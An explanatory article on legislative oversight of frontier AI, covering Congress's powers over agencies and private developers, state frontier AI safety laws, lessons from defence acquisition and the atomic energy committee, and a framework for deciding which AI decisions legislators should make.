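# Legislative oversight of frontier AI development and procurement

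## What legislatures oversee in frontier AI, and the powers they have

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model is a program that a developer trains on vast amounts of text and other data, and that customers use for many jobs, from writing software to summarising intelligence reports. A few companies lead the field, and the best known (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) are American.

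Legislative oversight is a legislature's review of how others carry out its laws, spend the money it approves and use the powers it delegates. A US statute of 1946 required committees of Congress to keep "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies in their charge, largely by studying the reports that agencies sent them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) leans towards a broader definition by the political scientist Joel Aberbach, which includes review while a programme is running as well as afterwards. The manual deals mainly with the executive branch. It says its lessons generally apply to private companies too, but applying them to companies is the hard part of overseeing frontier AI.

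What counts as "frontier" AI changes as the technology advances, but a statute needs a fixed threshold. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

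The threshold already excludes most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, which used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's training record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). On a plain reading, a company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but duties that attach to each new frontier model would not apply to its models below the threshold, however capable.

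### Government as customer, government as supervisor

When a defence ministry buys access to a model, it spends money that the legislature approved, under laws that the legislature passed. The legislature deals with the ministry rather than with the company that supplies the model. It can ask officials what they bought, what they paid, how they tested the model and who approved its use. Officials have to answer because their budget and legal powers depend on the legislature.

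A legislature has less hold over a developer that trains a model with its own money and sells it to the public, because there is no budget to cut and no minister in charge. It usually has no right to information from the developer until it passes a law requiring disclosure or opens an inquiry that can compel answers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that where targeted law is missing, oversight tends to fall to the courts, which apply existing tort, criminal and contract law. Its example is the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released a worm onto the early internet in 1988. However, courts generally act after the harm has happened, and only on the case before them.

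A law that makes companies deal with an agency can make overseeing those companies more like overseeing an agency, which is easier for a legislature. American exporters need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, so the Commerce Department has records of who wants to buy them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records that month. They showed that, by May, the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese buyers. The committee could publish these details of private business because a government agency held them. No federal statute creates comparable records on the training or testing of a frontier model.

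### What each power can compel

Congress's oversight authority follows from its power to make laws and grant money, although the US Constitution never mentions oversight. The Supreme Court has interpreted that authority broadly. Oversight powers apply very unequally to government departments and companies.

| Power | Over a government department | Over a private AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Creates, reorganises or abolishes agencies; sets their duties and limits | Can impose duties to disclose, report, accept an audit or stop |
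| Authorisation and appropriation | Sets up a programme, then grants money for stated purposes or forbids a use of it | Nothing directly; can shape the terms on which government buys |
| Confirmation of officials | Lets the Senate question a nominee about an agency's plans, and refuse the nominee | Nothing |
| Hearings | Testimony, often under oath | The same, if the witness agrees to come or is under subpoena |
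| Subpoenas | Documents and testimony, subject to claims of executive privilege | Documents and testimony, subject to the witness's constitutional rights |
| Audit offices | Examination of spending and performance | Little beyond what government's own dealings with the company reveal |

Authorisation and appropriation are separate steps in Washington. For defence, the armed services committees write the policy and the appropriations committees provide the money, account by account. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) gives the Army $56,052,343,000 for the pay, travel and allowances of its active-duty soldiers, and lists what the sum may cover. Even with such precise figures, it can be hard to tell which activities an account funds. In *At a Crossroads, Part I* (2018), Guenov and Ross draw on their time in senior posts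 in Congress and the executive. One of them, then at the Pentagon, briefed senior appropriations staff on an activity that cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and found that they did not know where it was in the budget. A department's subscription to an AI model could be just as hard to find.

The subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, is the oversight power that reaches furthest into private companies. All standing committees of the House and Senate can issue one, and it binds members of the public as well as officials. A committee needs a legislative purpose, but the Supreme Court held in 1927 that the potential for legislation was enough, and added in 1975 that an inquiry needs "no predictable end result". A committee can therefore subpoena an AI company's executives even though Congress has never passed a law about their models.

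The Congressional Research Service describes informal requests, staff calls and voluntary briefings as the predominant part of congressional investigation, with compulsion in reserve. House committees can also use depositions, in which a committee's lawyers question a witness under oath and in private, with no member of Congress in the room. This suits technical subjects better than a televised hearing, where members question in turns of a few minutes. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, a senator asked him about his earlier description of a chip bill as detrimental to the country. Huang replied that he did not recall it, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

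Even when courts enforce it, a subpoena can obtain only existing records and what witnesses remember. If a developer never tested whether its model could break into a power company's network, there is no test result to demand. Only a law or a contract can require the developer to run the test.

The powers described so far belong to a system of separated powers, in which the president and Congress are elected independently and neither can ordinarily dismiss the other. In a parliamentary system such as the United Kingdom's, the government lasts only while it keeps the confidence of the elected chamber. Ministers sit in parliament and routinely answer questions there. But the majority that could force a minister to produce a document is usually the minister's own party, which also passes the budget largely as the government wrote it. Committees can summon people and papers but rarely punish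 a refusal, and they can question candidates for some public posts but cannot block them. This makes the audit office more important. Britain's National Audit Office supports a Public Accounts Committee, which by convention is chaired by an opposition member. Australia is a mixed case, because its governments often lack a majority in the Senate, whose committees question officials closely about spending. The European Parliament approves the European Commission and can dismiss it as a body, but cannot formally propose a law itself. The systems differ less in their power over private developers, since all of them need a statute or a summons, though a parliamentary government with a secure majority can get the statute sooner.

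### Police patrols and fire alarms

A legislature needs some way to learn when to use these powers. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives the standard account in political science, which distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature looks for problems on its own initiative, inspecting a sample of what agencies do to catch and discourage violations. Examples include annual budget hearings and the hearings on waste, fraud and mismanagement that House rules require each standing committee to hold at least once every 120 days. In "fire alarm" oversight, the legislature sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and it responds when they do.

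Patrols take a lot of work, much of it spent on agencies that are doing nothing wrong. Alarms leave the watching to people who already have a reason to do it. A Congress that holds few inspections may therefore be relying on alarms rather than neglecting oversight. In 2014, for example, the press and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for care at government hospitals. Congress investigated and legislated within the year, without having inspected the waiting lists itself. The distinction between patrols and alarms leaves out much routine oversight, however. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed.

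Frontier AI makes both methods harder to use. Patrols were already short of staff. In 2018 the two armed services committees had about 100 staff between them to oversee nearly three million defence personnel. The defence appropriations subcommittees had fewer than a dozen each, and Guenov and Ross write that these staff often had to pick a few programmes to examine closely. Patrols also rely on their subject changing little between inspections. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. According to IT之家, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149 on a capabilities index that Anthropic uses. Pretraining loss, a common measure of how well the underlying model predicts text, hardly changed between them (0.904 and 0.902), because the gain came from a later stage of training. An annual report could have missed the whole advance, and a report based only on pretraining loss would have missed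 it however often it was published.

Fire-alarm oversight depends on people outside an organisation noticing problems. Veterans and their families knew about the delays they faced, but almost nobody outside an AI company can tell that a model misbehaved in an internal test, or that the company is using a system it has not released. Anthropic acknowledges this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which starts from the premise that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories.

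Outside evaluators invited in by a company see more, but they cannot always share what they find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after unusually deep access to the company. METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. That may well be a fair commercial reason, but it leaves legislators with little means of checking METR's conclusions.

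Legislatures can create channels for reporting AI safety incidents where none exist. New York will require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and within 24 in some cases, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. California allows 15 days and protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A weakness of these reporting rules is that they usually rely on companies to report their own incidents. Employees are the main alternative source of information, so oversight also depends on protecting them legally.

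Patrols and alarms are ways for a legislature to find out what is happening. It decides separately whether to step in before or after an agency or company acts. Advance controls are requirements that must be met before the action, such as a vote to approve funding, the confirmation of an official or a licence. Later review is an audit, hearing or investigation after the action. Advance controls can prevent harm, but they cause delay and require judging something before anyone has seen it in use. Later review has better evidence but cannot undo a release. Some duties resemble advance controls but are weaker. New York requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, but the report does not need the state's approval.

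### The American position in December 2026

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The best-known bill, the FRONTIER Act, is pending, and the accord that AI company heads signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. Proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting are circulating, but lawmakers have not agreed on which to include in a final law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

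Congress has moved faster on the electricity and chips that AI needs. On 3 December Trump signed a permitting law under which regulators will require new data centres to pay for the extra power they demand or build their own supply, AP reports in *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. On the same day, the last committee chair whose consent was needed agreed to the inclusion of three measures against chip sales to China in the annual defence bill, the NDAA, which has not yet passed.

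The only existing frontier safety laws are state laws, in California, New York and Illinois. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York adopted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits do not begin until 2028. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens cannot sue under it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

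Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November and take control on 3 January 2027. They have 260 of the 435 House seats, with two Louisiana runoffs due on 12 December, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Legislation will still be difficult because most Senate bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to join, and Trump can veto whatever passes, according to The Rio Times's *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Democrats do not have the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto.

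Investigating is much easier than legislating. New committee chairs will choose the subjects, and they can issue subpoenas without Republican votes or the president's signature. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and their outside allies have already signalled interest in how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. The new House will first need to renew most committees' power to take depositions. The standing rules give that power only to the Oversight Committee, and the resolution that extended it to nearly every other standing committee covers only the outgoing Congress.

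Congress has not settled whether a federal law should override the state laws, or whether the Senate should create a new committee for AI. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January.

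## Deciding what to leave to managers

A legislature can control almost any decision a government department makes. Congress could give the Pentagon money for AI and ask a year later what it achieved. It could also specify by law which model the Pentagon buys, from which company, and how officers must test it. Both are lawful, so members need some other way to tell which decisions they should make themselves.

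The usual guide is how a company divides decisions between its board and its managers. The board sets goals and risk limits, approves the largest commitments (such as a takeover or a new factory), appoints the chief executive and reviews results. Managers choose the designs, suppliers, schedules and staff. They answer to the board for what they deliver, and the board answers to shareholders for the company's direction and its choice of chief executive.

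In government, board-level oversight means setting goals and limits, approving major commitments and reviewing results, without directing daily work. Management-level oversight means taking part in the decisions that run a programme, or directing them. Legislators answer to voters for the goals, limits and funding, while officials answer to legislators for how they work within those bounds. In *Congressional Restraint Is Key to Successful Defense Acquisition Reform*, Baker Spring (2005) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called Congress the government's "rough equivalent of a corporate board of directors" and complained that it did not behave like one.

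### The Packard Commission's complaint

The best-known version of that complaint came from a commission on defence management that President Reagan set up in 1985 under David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard and a former deputy secretary of defence. The public had been reading about weapons that did not work and absurdly expensive wrenches and toilet seats. Most of the Packard Commission's *A Quest for Excellence* (1986) concerns the Pentagon's failings, but one part deals with Congress, whose focus the commissioners called "myopic and misdirected". Members gave real attention only to the coming year's budget, and within it to the line items, the separate entries for each purchase or activity.

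The commissioners used the 1985 budget as an example. Congress changed more than 1,800 programmes in it and ordered 458 studies, including one on whether military shops could sell lamb products. It also cut the president's request by $20.5 billion, but only $0.5 billion of that came from cancelling programmes or ending purchases. The rest came from buying at a different rate, trimming personnel and adjusting the financing. On these figures, Congress made well over a thousand management decisions but very few of the decisions a board exists to make, such as whether a project should continue.

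Packard asked Congress to resist its "inveterate tendency to legislate management practices" and to concentrate on overall defence posture and military performance. His commission proposed that Congress examine each major weapon closely twice, at the start of full-scale engineering development and at the start of high-rate production. Each time, the Pentagon would give Congress a baseline of the weapon's expected cost, schedule and performance, and senior officials would vouch for it. The commissioners thought of the baseline as a contract between the two branches. A programme that kept to it would face lighter scrutiny in the years between the reviews. They also wanted two-year budgets with line items grouped by military purpose. The B-1 bomber, for example, would appear under nuclear force modernisation instead of Air Force aircraft, so that members could weigh it against other nuclear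 weapons.

In 1985, the political scientist Robert Art drew a similar line between policy oversight and programme oversight. In policy oversight, legislators consider what the armed forces are for and whether the budget fits that purpose. In programme oversight, they check each item's cost and schedule. Art thought Congress did plenty of work on programmes and too little on policy. For AI, legislators would be overseeing policy if they debated whether the Army should let software propose targets, and overseeing a programme if they asked why the contract for that software was four months late.

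In 1959 Congress began to require that a law authorise the armed services' principal weapons programmes. Dawson (1962) described this as a deliberate attempt by Congress to gain more control over some strategic decisions. By the 1980s, however, the authorising and appropriating committees had become rivals over line items, according to the Packard Commission.

Congress followed little of the advice it was given. Two years later, its audit office, now the Government Accountability Office, reviewed progress in *Status of Recommendations by Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management* (1988). The review found that Congress had applied the milestone approach to four programmes but had reduced neither the overlap between committees nor the number of reports it demanded. Officials had counted 319 recurring reports required by statute and were drafting a bill to end 97 of them. Appropriations committee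 staff told the auditors that a budget arranged by military purpose would not help them in their work.

The complaint also deserves some skepticism, because it tends to come from those being supervised. *Acquisition Reform* (McKinney, Gholz and Sapolsky, 1994) reviews six large official studies that touched on defence buying. In 1970 a presidential panel warned that Congress was developing a tendency to micromanage the Pentagon. Two years later a commission created by Congress urged it to inform itself better and to act as a check. The paper concludes that each panel's view of Congress reflected its origins, which is relevant to Packard's panel because it was also presidential.

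### Credit for provisions, not hearings

Peter Levine's view is harder to discount because he wrote defence legislation for the Senate Armed Services Committee before taking senior posts in the Pentagon. The Acquisition Talk blog post *Has Congress descended from oversight to micromanagement?* records an exchange between him and Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. Work argued that Congress had gone beyond measured oversight into micromanagement over the previous ten years. He pointed to the length of the NDAA, an order to split the Pentagon's acquisition office, and the post of chief management officer, which Congress created and then decided it did not want. Levine replied that this was "probably true".

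His explanation is that members and their staff earn a reputation by finding a problem and drafting a provision to fix it. Thirty years earlier, a member could earn one by holding a hearing, but hearings have lost standing and few people watch them. The NDAA is one of the few bills that still pass, so everyone in a Congress of 535 members wants a provision in it. Spring found that the defence authorisation act grew from 19 pages in 1973 to 388 in 2004. Page counts are a crude measure, but it is hard to attribute a twentyfold increase to drafting style.

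Levine (2021), in *Senate Armed Services Committee Hearing on Defense Management Challenges and Opportunities*, admitted that when he was writing provisions, he had not understood that having so many weakened each one. A senior official can give personal effort to only a handful a year. For example, Congress had passed some 250 provisions in its previous two terms, and the Pentagon left most of them undone while it set up a new acquisition organisation that Congress had also ordered (Levine, 2019, *Ten Rules for Defense Management Reform*).

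A provision may change nothing even when officials have time to carry it out. In 1986 Congress wrote into law a preference for commercial products over items made specially for the military. Three years later, one of Levine's first hearings was about why the military's buying had not changed. Buying began to change in 1994, when the defence secretary, William Perry, ordered his department to stop using military specifications except as a last resort.

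In his testimony, Levine identified four useful things Congress can do: give officials new legal authorities, set priorities, provide money and conduct oversight. All four are suitable roles for a board. But setting priorities works only when done sparingly, and restraint will be hard with AI because the subject is popular and the NDAA is the most likely vehicle for anything a member wants to enact about it.

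### What detailed direction costs

A legislature that approves every detail shares the blame for the result. A reader of the blog Acquisition Talk argued that the more Congress decides in advance, the less it can fault the Pentagon afterwards, since officials may have been making the best of a bad idea that Congress forced on them. The blog's author agreed. Members who approved a programme based on false information can still object to the falsehood, but the argument is strongest where members made the choice themselves. If a statute requires the Army to use one company's model and the model fails in the field, the officers can truthfully say that they obeyed the law, and the committee that wrote the provision is badly placed to investigate.

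Detailed direction also makes programmes unstable. In the 1986 budget the appropriations committees funded more than 150 line items, worth $5.7 billion, that the armed services committees had authorised at a lower level or not at all. When the Packard Commission reported, halfway through the year, the Pentagon still could not commit the money. Two senators proposed dividing the missile defence budget into 11 accounts, each with its own ceiling, and Congress settled on five. Spring quotes Senator John Warner, who called it the largest incursion yet into the executive's authority to manage a programme. Such ceilings make it hard for a manager to move money from a failing approach to one that works. Waiting a year for permission may harm an AI programme more than a radar programme, because the supplier may already have replaced the model being bought.

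Local interests are the least respectable reason for legislating in detail and possibly the most common. In 1986 defence made up more than 70 per cent of the spending that Congress could control, according to *Red Tape and Watchdogs*, a Los Angeles Times editorial on Packard's findings. Politics often determined whether the Pentagon built a weapon, where, and out of what. McKinney and colleagues add that members have resisted plans to centralise buying, because a scattered system gives each of them more chances to influence a programme. Local interests could affect AI programmes too, even if AI seems less tied to place than shipbuilding, because data centres are built in members' districts.

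Oversight also affects the people being supervised. Spring cites one missile-defence programme that had to deal with more than 900 issues for Pentagon reviews in six months, which took 75,000 hours of government labour, 250,000 hours of contractors' labour and $22 million. He blames managers' fear of hostile hearings, but that is a guess about motive, since the reviews were the Pentagon's own. An earlier Heritage paper, Crackel's *Pentagon Management Problems*, is more relevant to AI. It argues that the way Congress budgets leads the services to protect marginal programmes and discourages tests that would reveal weakness. If a programme loses its funding over a bad result, its managers have a reason not to look for one. Tests provide most of the evidence about a frontier model, so a committee that punishes every poor score may get less of that evidence.

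### When a board should look closer

In an editorial, the Los Angeles Times accepted much of Packard's criticism but recalled that the Pentagon's own mismanagement had led to the commission. It thought a department with that record hardly needed "a longer leash".

Managers are optimistic about their own programmes, even when they are honest. Levine said in his exchange with Work that the people closest to a programme have such a strong incentive to keep it going that they naturally make unrealistic forecasts. Weapons programmes have often overrun their managers' forecasts, which supports his point. A legislature that relies on managers' progress reports will therefore learn about problems late.

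Congress has sometimes done well by going further. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 rearranged the military chain of command, putting all forces in an area of operations under one commander, although the Pentagon's leaders at first opposed it. Packard told Congress to leave this sort of organisational detail alone, yet his own commission had asked for much of it. Levine calls the act the gold standard for change in the Pentagon. He credits its focus on one well-defined problem and the persistence of its sponsors. Thirty years later, senators still began by asking senior nominees whether they supported it. He also rates highly a 2009 law that tightened the early decisions on major weapons. He drafted that law, so he is not a neutral judge of it, and critics say that it put cost control ahead of innovation.

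An official whose post is created by statute still needs the secretary's backing. The Congress that passed Goldwater-Nichols also created a new under secretary to run defence acquisition, again on Packard's advice. Richard Godwin, the first to hold the post, found that senior colleagues could appeal over his head to the secretary, and he resigned within a year. According to GAO, Perry, then a member of Packard's commission, told a hearing that the Pentagon had followed the acquisition reforms "in form but not in substance".

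Managers control the information about their projects, which gives members another reason to oversee them closely. Representative Jim Himes suggested in an interview that Congress might dial back oversight of research a little and accept that a project planned for one year will take three. Acquisition Talk's *Is Congress ready to rethink DoD oversight?* disagrees. It argues that keeping to a plan does not show that the plan was good, so members should ask what the managers have learned for the money and whether continuing is worth more than the alternatives. A board would ask the same questions, but members cannot judge the answers without test results and records, which the managers hold. A committee can insist on seeing that evidence without telling anyone how to do the work. This is probably the most useful kind of close oversight for frontier AI.

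Finally, some errors are permanent, as when an agency gives away a secret or a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) for anyone to copy. A legislature has a strong claim to a say before such decisions are made, and Congress pressed that claim furthest in nuclear energy.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In 1946, atomic energy was secret, hard to understand and potentially catastrophic. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of it to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the commission. The 9/11 Commission later suggested the joint committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, and the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) examines how it worked.

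All bills on atomic energy went to the joint committee. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had the power to legislate. When the two chambers passed different versions of a bill, the committee's members negotiated the compromise. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee insisted on hearing about decisions while they were still pending. It could use the commission's staff and facilities, and it also employed about 20 people of its own, while a 1946 law allowed most committees ten.

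From 1951 it also had a form of legislative veto, a procedure by which Congress could block an executive action without passing a law. Before the commission shared restricted atomic data with another country, it had to submit the proposal to the committee and wait thirty days while Congress was in session. Advance control made sense there because the commission could not take back data it had shared. But Congress later applied the procedure to long-term electricity contracts and certain payments to contractors, which are ordinary management decisions.

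By the late 1950s the committee was almost a second management. It ignored the president's budget ceilings when they excluded projects it wanted, and from 1957 it used authorising bills to start projects the executive opposed. Its senators approved John McCone as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency. The committee usually did not need to legislate or veto, because officials settled matters with it in private.

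H. L. Nieburg, writing in 1962, credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, the survival of the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, despite opposition from admirals, and nearly all of the civilian nuclear power programme. In a 1961 study, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal called it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. They judged that without it the country would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. These achievements came from promoting atomic energy, and they do not show that the committee was good at finding out what was going wrong.

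Representative Craig Hosmer, a member of the committee, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policy matters belonged to the committee and which to the Atomic Energy Commission, and even of what counted as policy rather than administration. Members defended the decisions because they had helped make them. In the early years the committee generally protected the commission from critics elsewhere in Congress, and once kept the Senate in session until dawn to get it a budget compromise.

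The rest of Congress could not easily form its own view either, because the committee kept the information to itself. Senator Stuart Symington had served for years on the Armed Services Committee without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971. He was shocked by how close the joint committee was to the Pentagon, and especially by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear programme.

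As commercial reactors opened, people began to worry about accidents, waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Critics objected that the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency. The joint committee had the same conflict of interest, and in 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster" for the industry. The House stripped it of its power in January 1977, and Congress abolished it that August. The conflict of interest was only part of the cause, since a new majority also wanted to slow nuclear power down. But the members who knew most about nuclear energy had spent thirty years building it up, which made them poor judges of its dangers.

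Congress could not easily repeat the experiment. In 1983 the Supreme Court held the legislative veto unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the joint committee never faced a Congress in which different parties controlled the two chambers, and that most members had little interest in its subject and deferred to it. Few members are indifferent to AI. The legal right to be "fully and currently informed" is easier to copy, and both intelligence committees have had it in the same words since the 1970s. The 9/11 Commission nevertheless found intelligence oversight dysfunctional, so that wording alone does not ensure effective oversight.

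### Where the comparison with a board fails

A dozen company directors can agree on one instruction and give it to one chief executive. Congress has hundreds of members and many committees. *Burros, Bureaucrats, and Reformers* (1986), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a magazine for supporters of the Air Force, reports one congressman's count of 46 committees and subcommittees with oversight of defence. Directors owe a duty to the whole company, whereas each member of Congress represents a single state or district. Members also belong to two parties, and the president's opponents may gain when his programmes fail. The Packard Commission wanted the Pentagon's head of acquisition to work like a chief executive, but it had trouble fitting Congress into this model. In place of a board, it listed the secretary of defence, the president and Congress.

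A board can replace a chief executive it has lost confidence in, but Congress can dismiss the people who manage defence programmes only through impeachment, which is rare and cumbersome. The Senate can reject a nominee, but most programme managers never come before it. This probably explains some of the micromanagement, because members who distrust a manager they cannot remove can only cut his funding or write him instructions. A parliamentary majority can at least remove the ministers at the top, though the officials below them stay.

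The comparison between a legislature and a board of directors mostly fails for private AI developers. These companies already have boards, and a legislature has no standing to set their goals, approve their investments or choose their executives. It can still restrain them, as a director would, by setting limits in law, requiring information and punishing violations.

### A test for sorting decisions

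The board comparison is still a fair starting point for government programmes, but "act like a board" is too vague to settle a particular case. Four questions help to do that.

- Can someone reverse the decision if it turns out badly? If not, the legislature has a stronger claim to decide beforehand.
- Does it turn on values or on technical knowledge? Election gives members authority over how much risk the public should bear. It does not make them better at designing a test.
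- Who holds the information? Where managers or developers hold it, members who make the choice themselves are guessing. They do better to leave the choice and demand the evidence.
- How fast do the facts change? A statute may stand for years, so it should not contain anything that will be out of date in months.

The answers sometimes conflict, usually because one decision contains two, in which case it helps to split the decision. The five decisions below come up in overseeing AI.

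| Decision | Reversible? | Values or technical? | Who holds the information | Pace of change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Mostly, in the next budget | Values | Legislature and executive | Yearly | Legislature |
| Forbidden uses | The harm often is not | Values | Largely public | Slow | Legislature |
| Choice of supplier | Yes, if the contract allows an exit | Technical | The buying department | Months | Managers |
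| Evaluation method | Yes | Technical | Developers and specialist testers | Months | Independent specialists |
| Threshold for halting a system | A halt is; the harm may not be | Both | Developer or operator | Months | Split |

Total spending is the clearest case of a decision that belongs to legislators, since no engineer can say whether a country should spend its next billion on AI, ships or hospitals. But the total is hard to see because AI subscriptions can go unnoticed in larger accounts. Members should ask for one figure for AI, broken down by purpose as Packard proposed for nuclear forces, and avoid dividing it into small accounts with separate ceilings.

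Forbidden uses belong in statute for similar reasons. New models do not reopen the moral and constitutional questions of whether a machine may decide to kill someone or whether an agency may use AI to watch citizens without a warrant. The law should describe the act rather than the technology, because a ban that names a type of software will not cover whatever replaces it. Officials can then work out how to comply and show the committee that they have.

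Members do most harm when they choose suppliers, because local interests are strong and the best model this spring may not be the best by autumn. They can set the rules of competition and exclude suppliers that a hostile state controls, which is a judgement about national risk. They also have reason to step in when a choice becomes irreversible. If a department is about to build its systems so tightly around one company's model that it could not switch, it is making a major commitment that a board would expect to approve.

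Members should require that someone other than the seller or the programme manager run tests and that the results reach the committee, but they should not choose the test. A statute that relied on pretraining loss, for instance, would have missed the advance from GPT-4o to o3. Managers who might lose money over a bad result should not control whether anyone looks for it, because of the incentive Crackel described.

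The threshold for halting a system is the hardest of the five because it combines a value judgement with a technical one. Elected members should decide how much risk of a serious cyberattack the public should accept, while specialists should decide which test score indicates that risk, and their answer will change. The law can specify the harms and who must halt the system, and require written reasons before it restarts. An agency can set the measurable trigger and revise it, telling the legislature each time. A number written into the statute can quickly become outdated, as the states' training threshold for frontier models already has. The operator must be free to halt the system immediately without permission, because an unnecessary halt usually does much less harm than a late one.

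A private developer decides how much to spend in total and which suppliers to use. The legislature can still set rules on uses, evaluation and halting, but it has to do so by statute.

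## What defence acquisition shows

Congress has overseen major weapons programmes for longer than almost any other expensive technology. It authorises each one, pays for it year by year, receives regular reports on its cost and has its own auditors. The results are still poor. The Pentagon's largest programmes now take more than 12 years on average to produce a first usable version, and some have ended after years of work with little to deploy. Congress had warnings long before anyone stopped the work, so a lack of information was often not the main problem.

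### From authorisation to audit

A major weapon goes through both the NDAA and the appropriations act each year. In the NDAA, the armed services committees list the amount they think the programme should receive, and they can attach conditions, such as a test that the weapon must pass before production starts. The appropriations committees can choose a different amount, and neither set of committees has to follow the president's request. Gettinger's *FY2026 Defense Budget* (2026) reports that, for 2026, Congress authorised and appropriated more discretionary money for Arleigh Burke destroyers and Virginia-class submarines than the Pentagon had requested.

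The appropriations act divides the money into budget lines, usually with a weapon's research on one line and its production on another. Each sum must be committed within a set period, generally two years for research and three for most procurement. An office loses whatever it has not committed by then, which gives managers a reason to sign contracts quickly.

Programmes rarely go to plan, so officials often want to move money. They can shift small sums between lines in the same account on their own authority. For larger sums, or to start something new, they first ask the defence committees in both chambers. Moving money between accounts requires statutory permission, and the appropriations act caps the yearly total. The committees' right to refuse a request rests largely on custom, because the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983. The Pentagon normally respects a refusal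 because the same committees will write its next budget. In 2019, however, it moved $1 billion towards barriers on the Mexican border over the objections of House committees.

The main cost report is the Selected Acquisition Report, which compares a programme's cost, schedule and performance with its baseline. Congress should receive one within 30 days of the president's budget each year. It should also receive one after any quarter in which the cost rises by 15 per cent or a major milestone slips by six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). The system depends on the Pentagon sending the reports. When GAO prepared its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, the newest comprehensive set available was from December 2023. Officials told GAO that there was no full set for fiscal year 2024 because the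 next budget request lacked the usual multi-year spending plan.

GAO's annual assessment gives Congress a view from outside the Pentagon. A statute requires it until 2029, along with a separate report on information technology. The auditors collect programme documents, send questionnaires to the offices that run the programmes and interview officials. They can recommend changes but not order them.

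### The Nunn-McCurdy rule

The Nunn-McCurdy rule, which Congress passed in 1982, is harder for members to ignore than a cost report or an audit. It takes effect when a programme's costs grow by a fixed percentage and, in the worst cases, ends the programme unless the defence secretary intervenes.

The rule measures unit cost, the average cost of each missile, aircraft or ship, in two ways:

- Programme acquisition unit cost = (development + procurement + related construction) ÷ number of units
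- Procurement unit cost = procurement ÷ number of units bought

Officials adjust both unit costs for inflation and compare each with the programme's original baseline and its current one, which may have changed since the programme began. Using the original baseline stops the Pentagon from hiding growth by revising its estimate a little at a time. Growth in either unit cost against either baseline is enough for a breach.

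| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | At least 15% | At least 30% | Report to Congress |
| Critical | At least 25% | At least 50% | Report, review, and termination unless the secretary certifies the programme |

These percentages come from govinfo's *Cost growth definitions; applicability of reporting requirements; constant base year dollars*, an official copy of the law from before the FY2026 NDAA. That act appears not to have changed them. Counsel Stack's 2026 copy of the same section lists no amendment since 2021, even though Counsel Stack records the act's changes to a related section.

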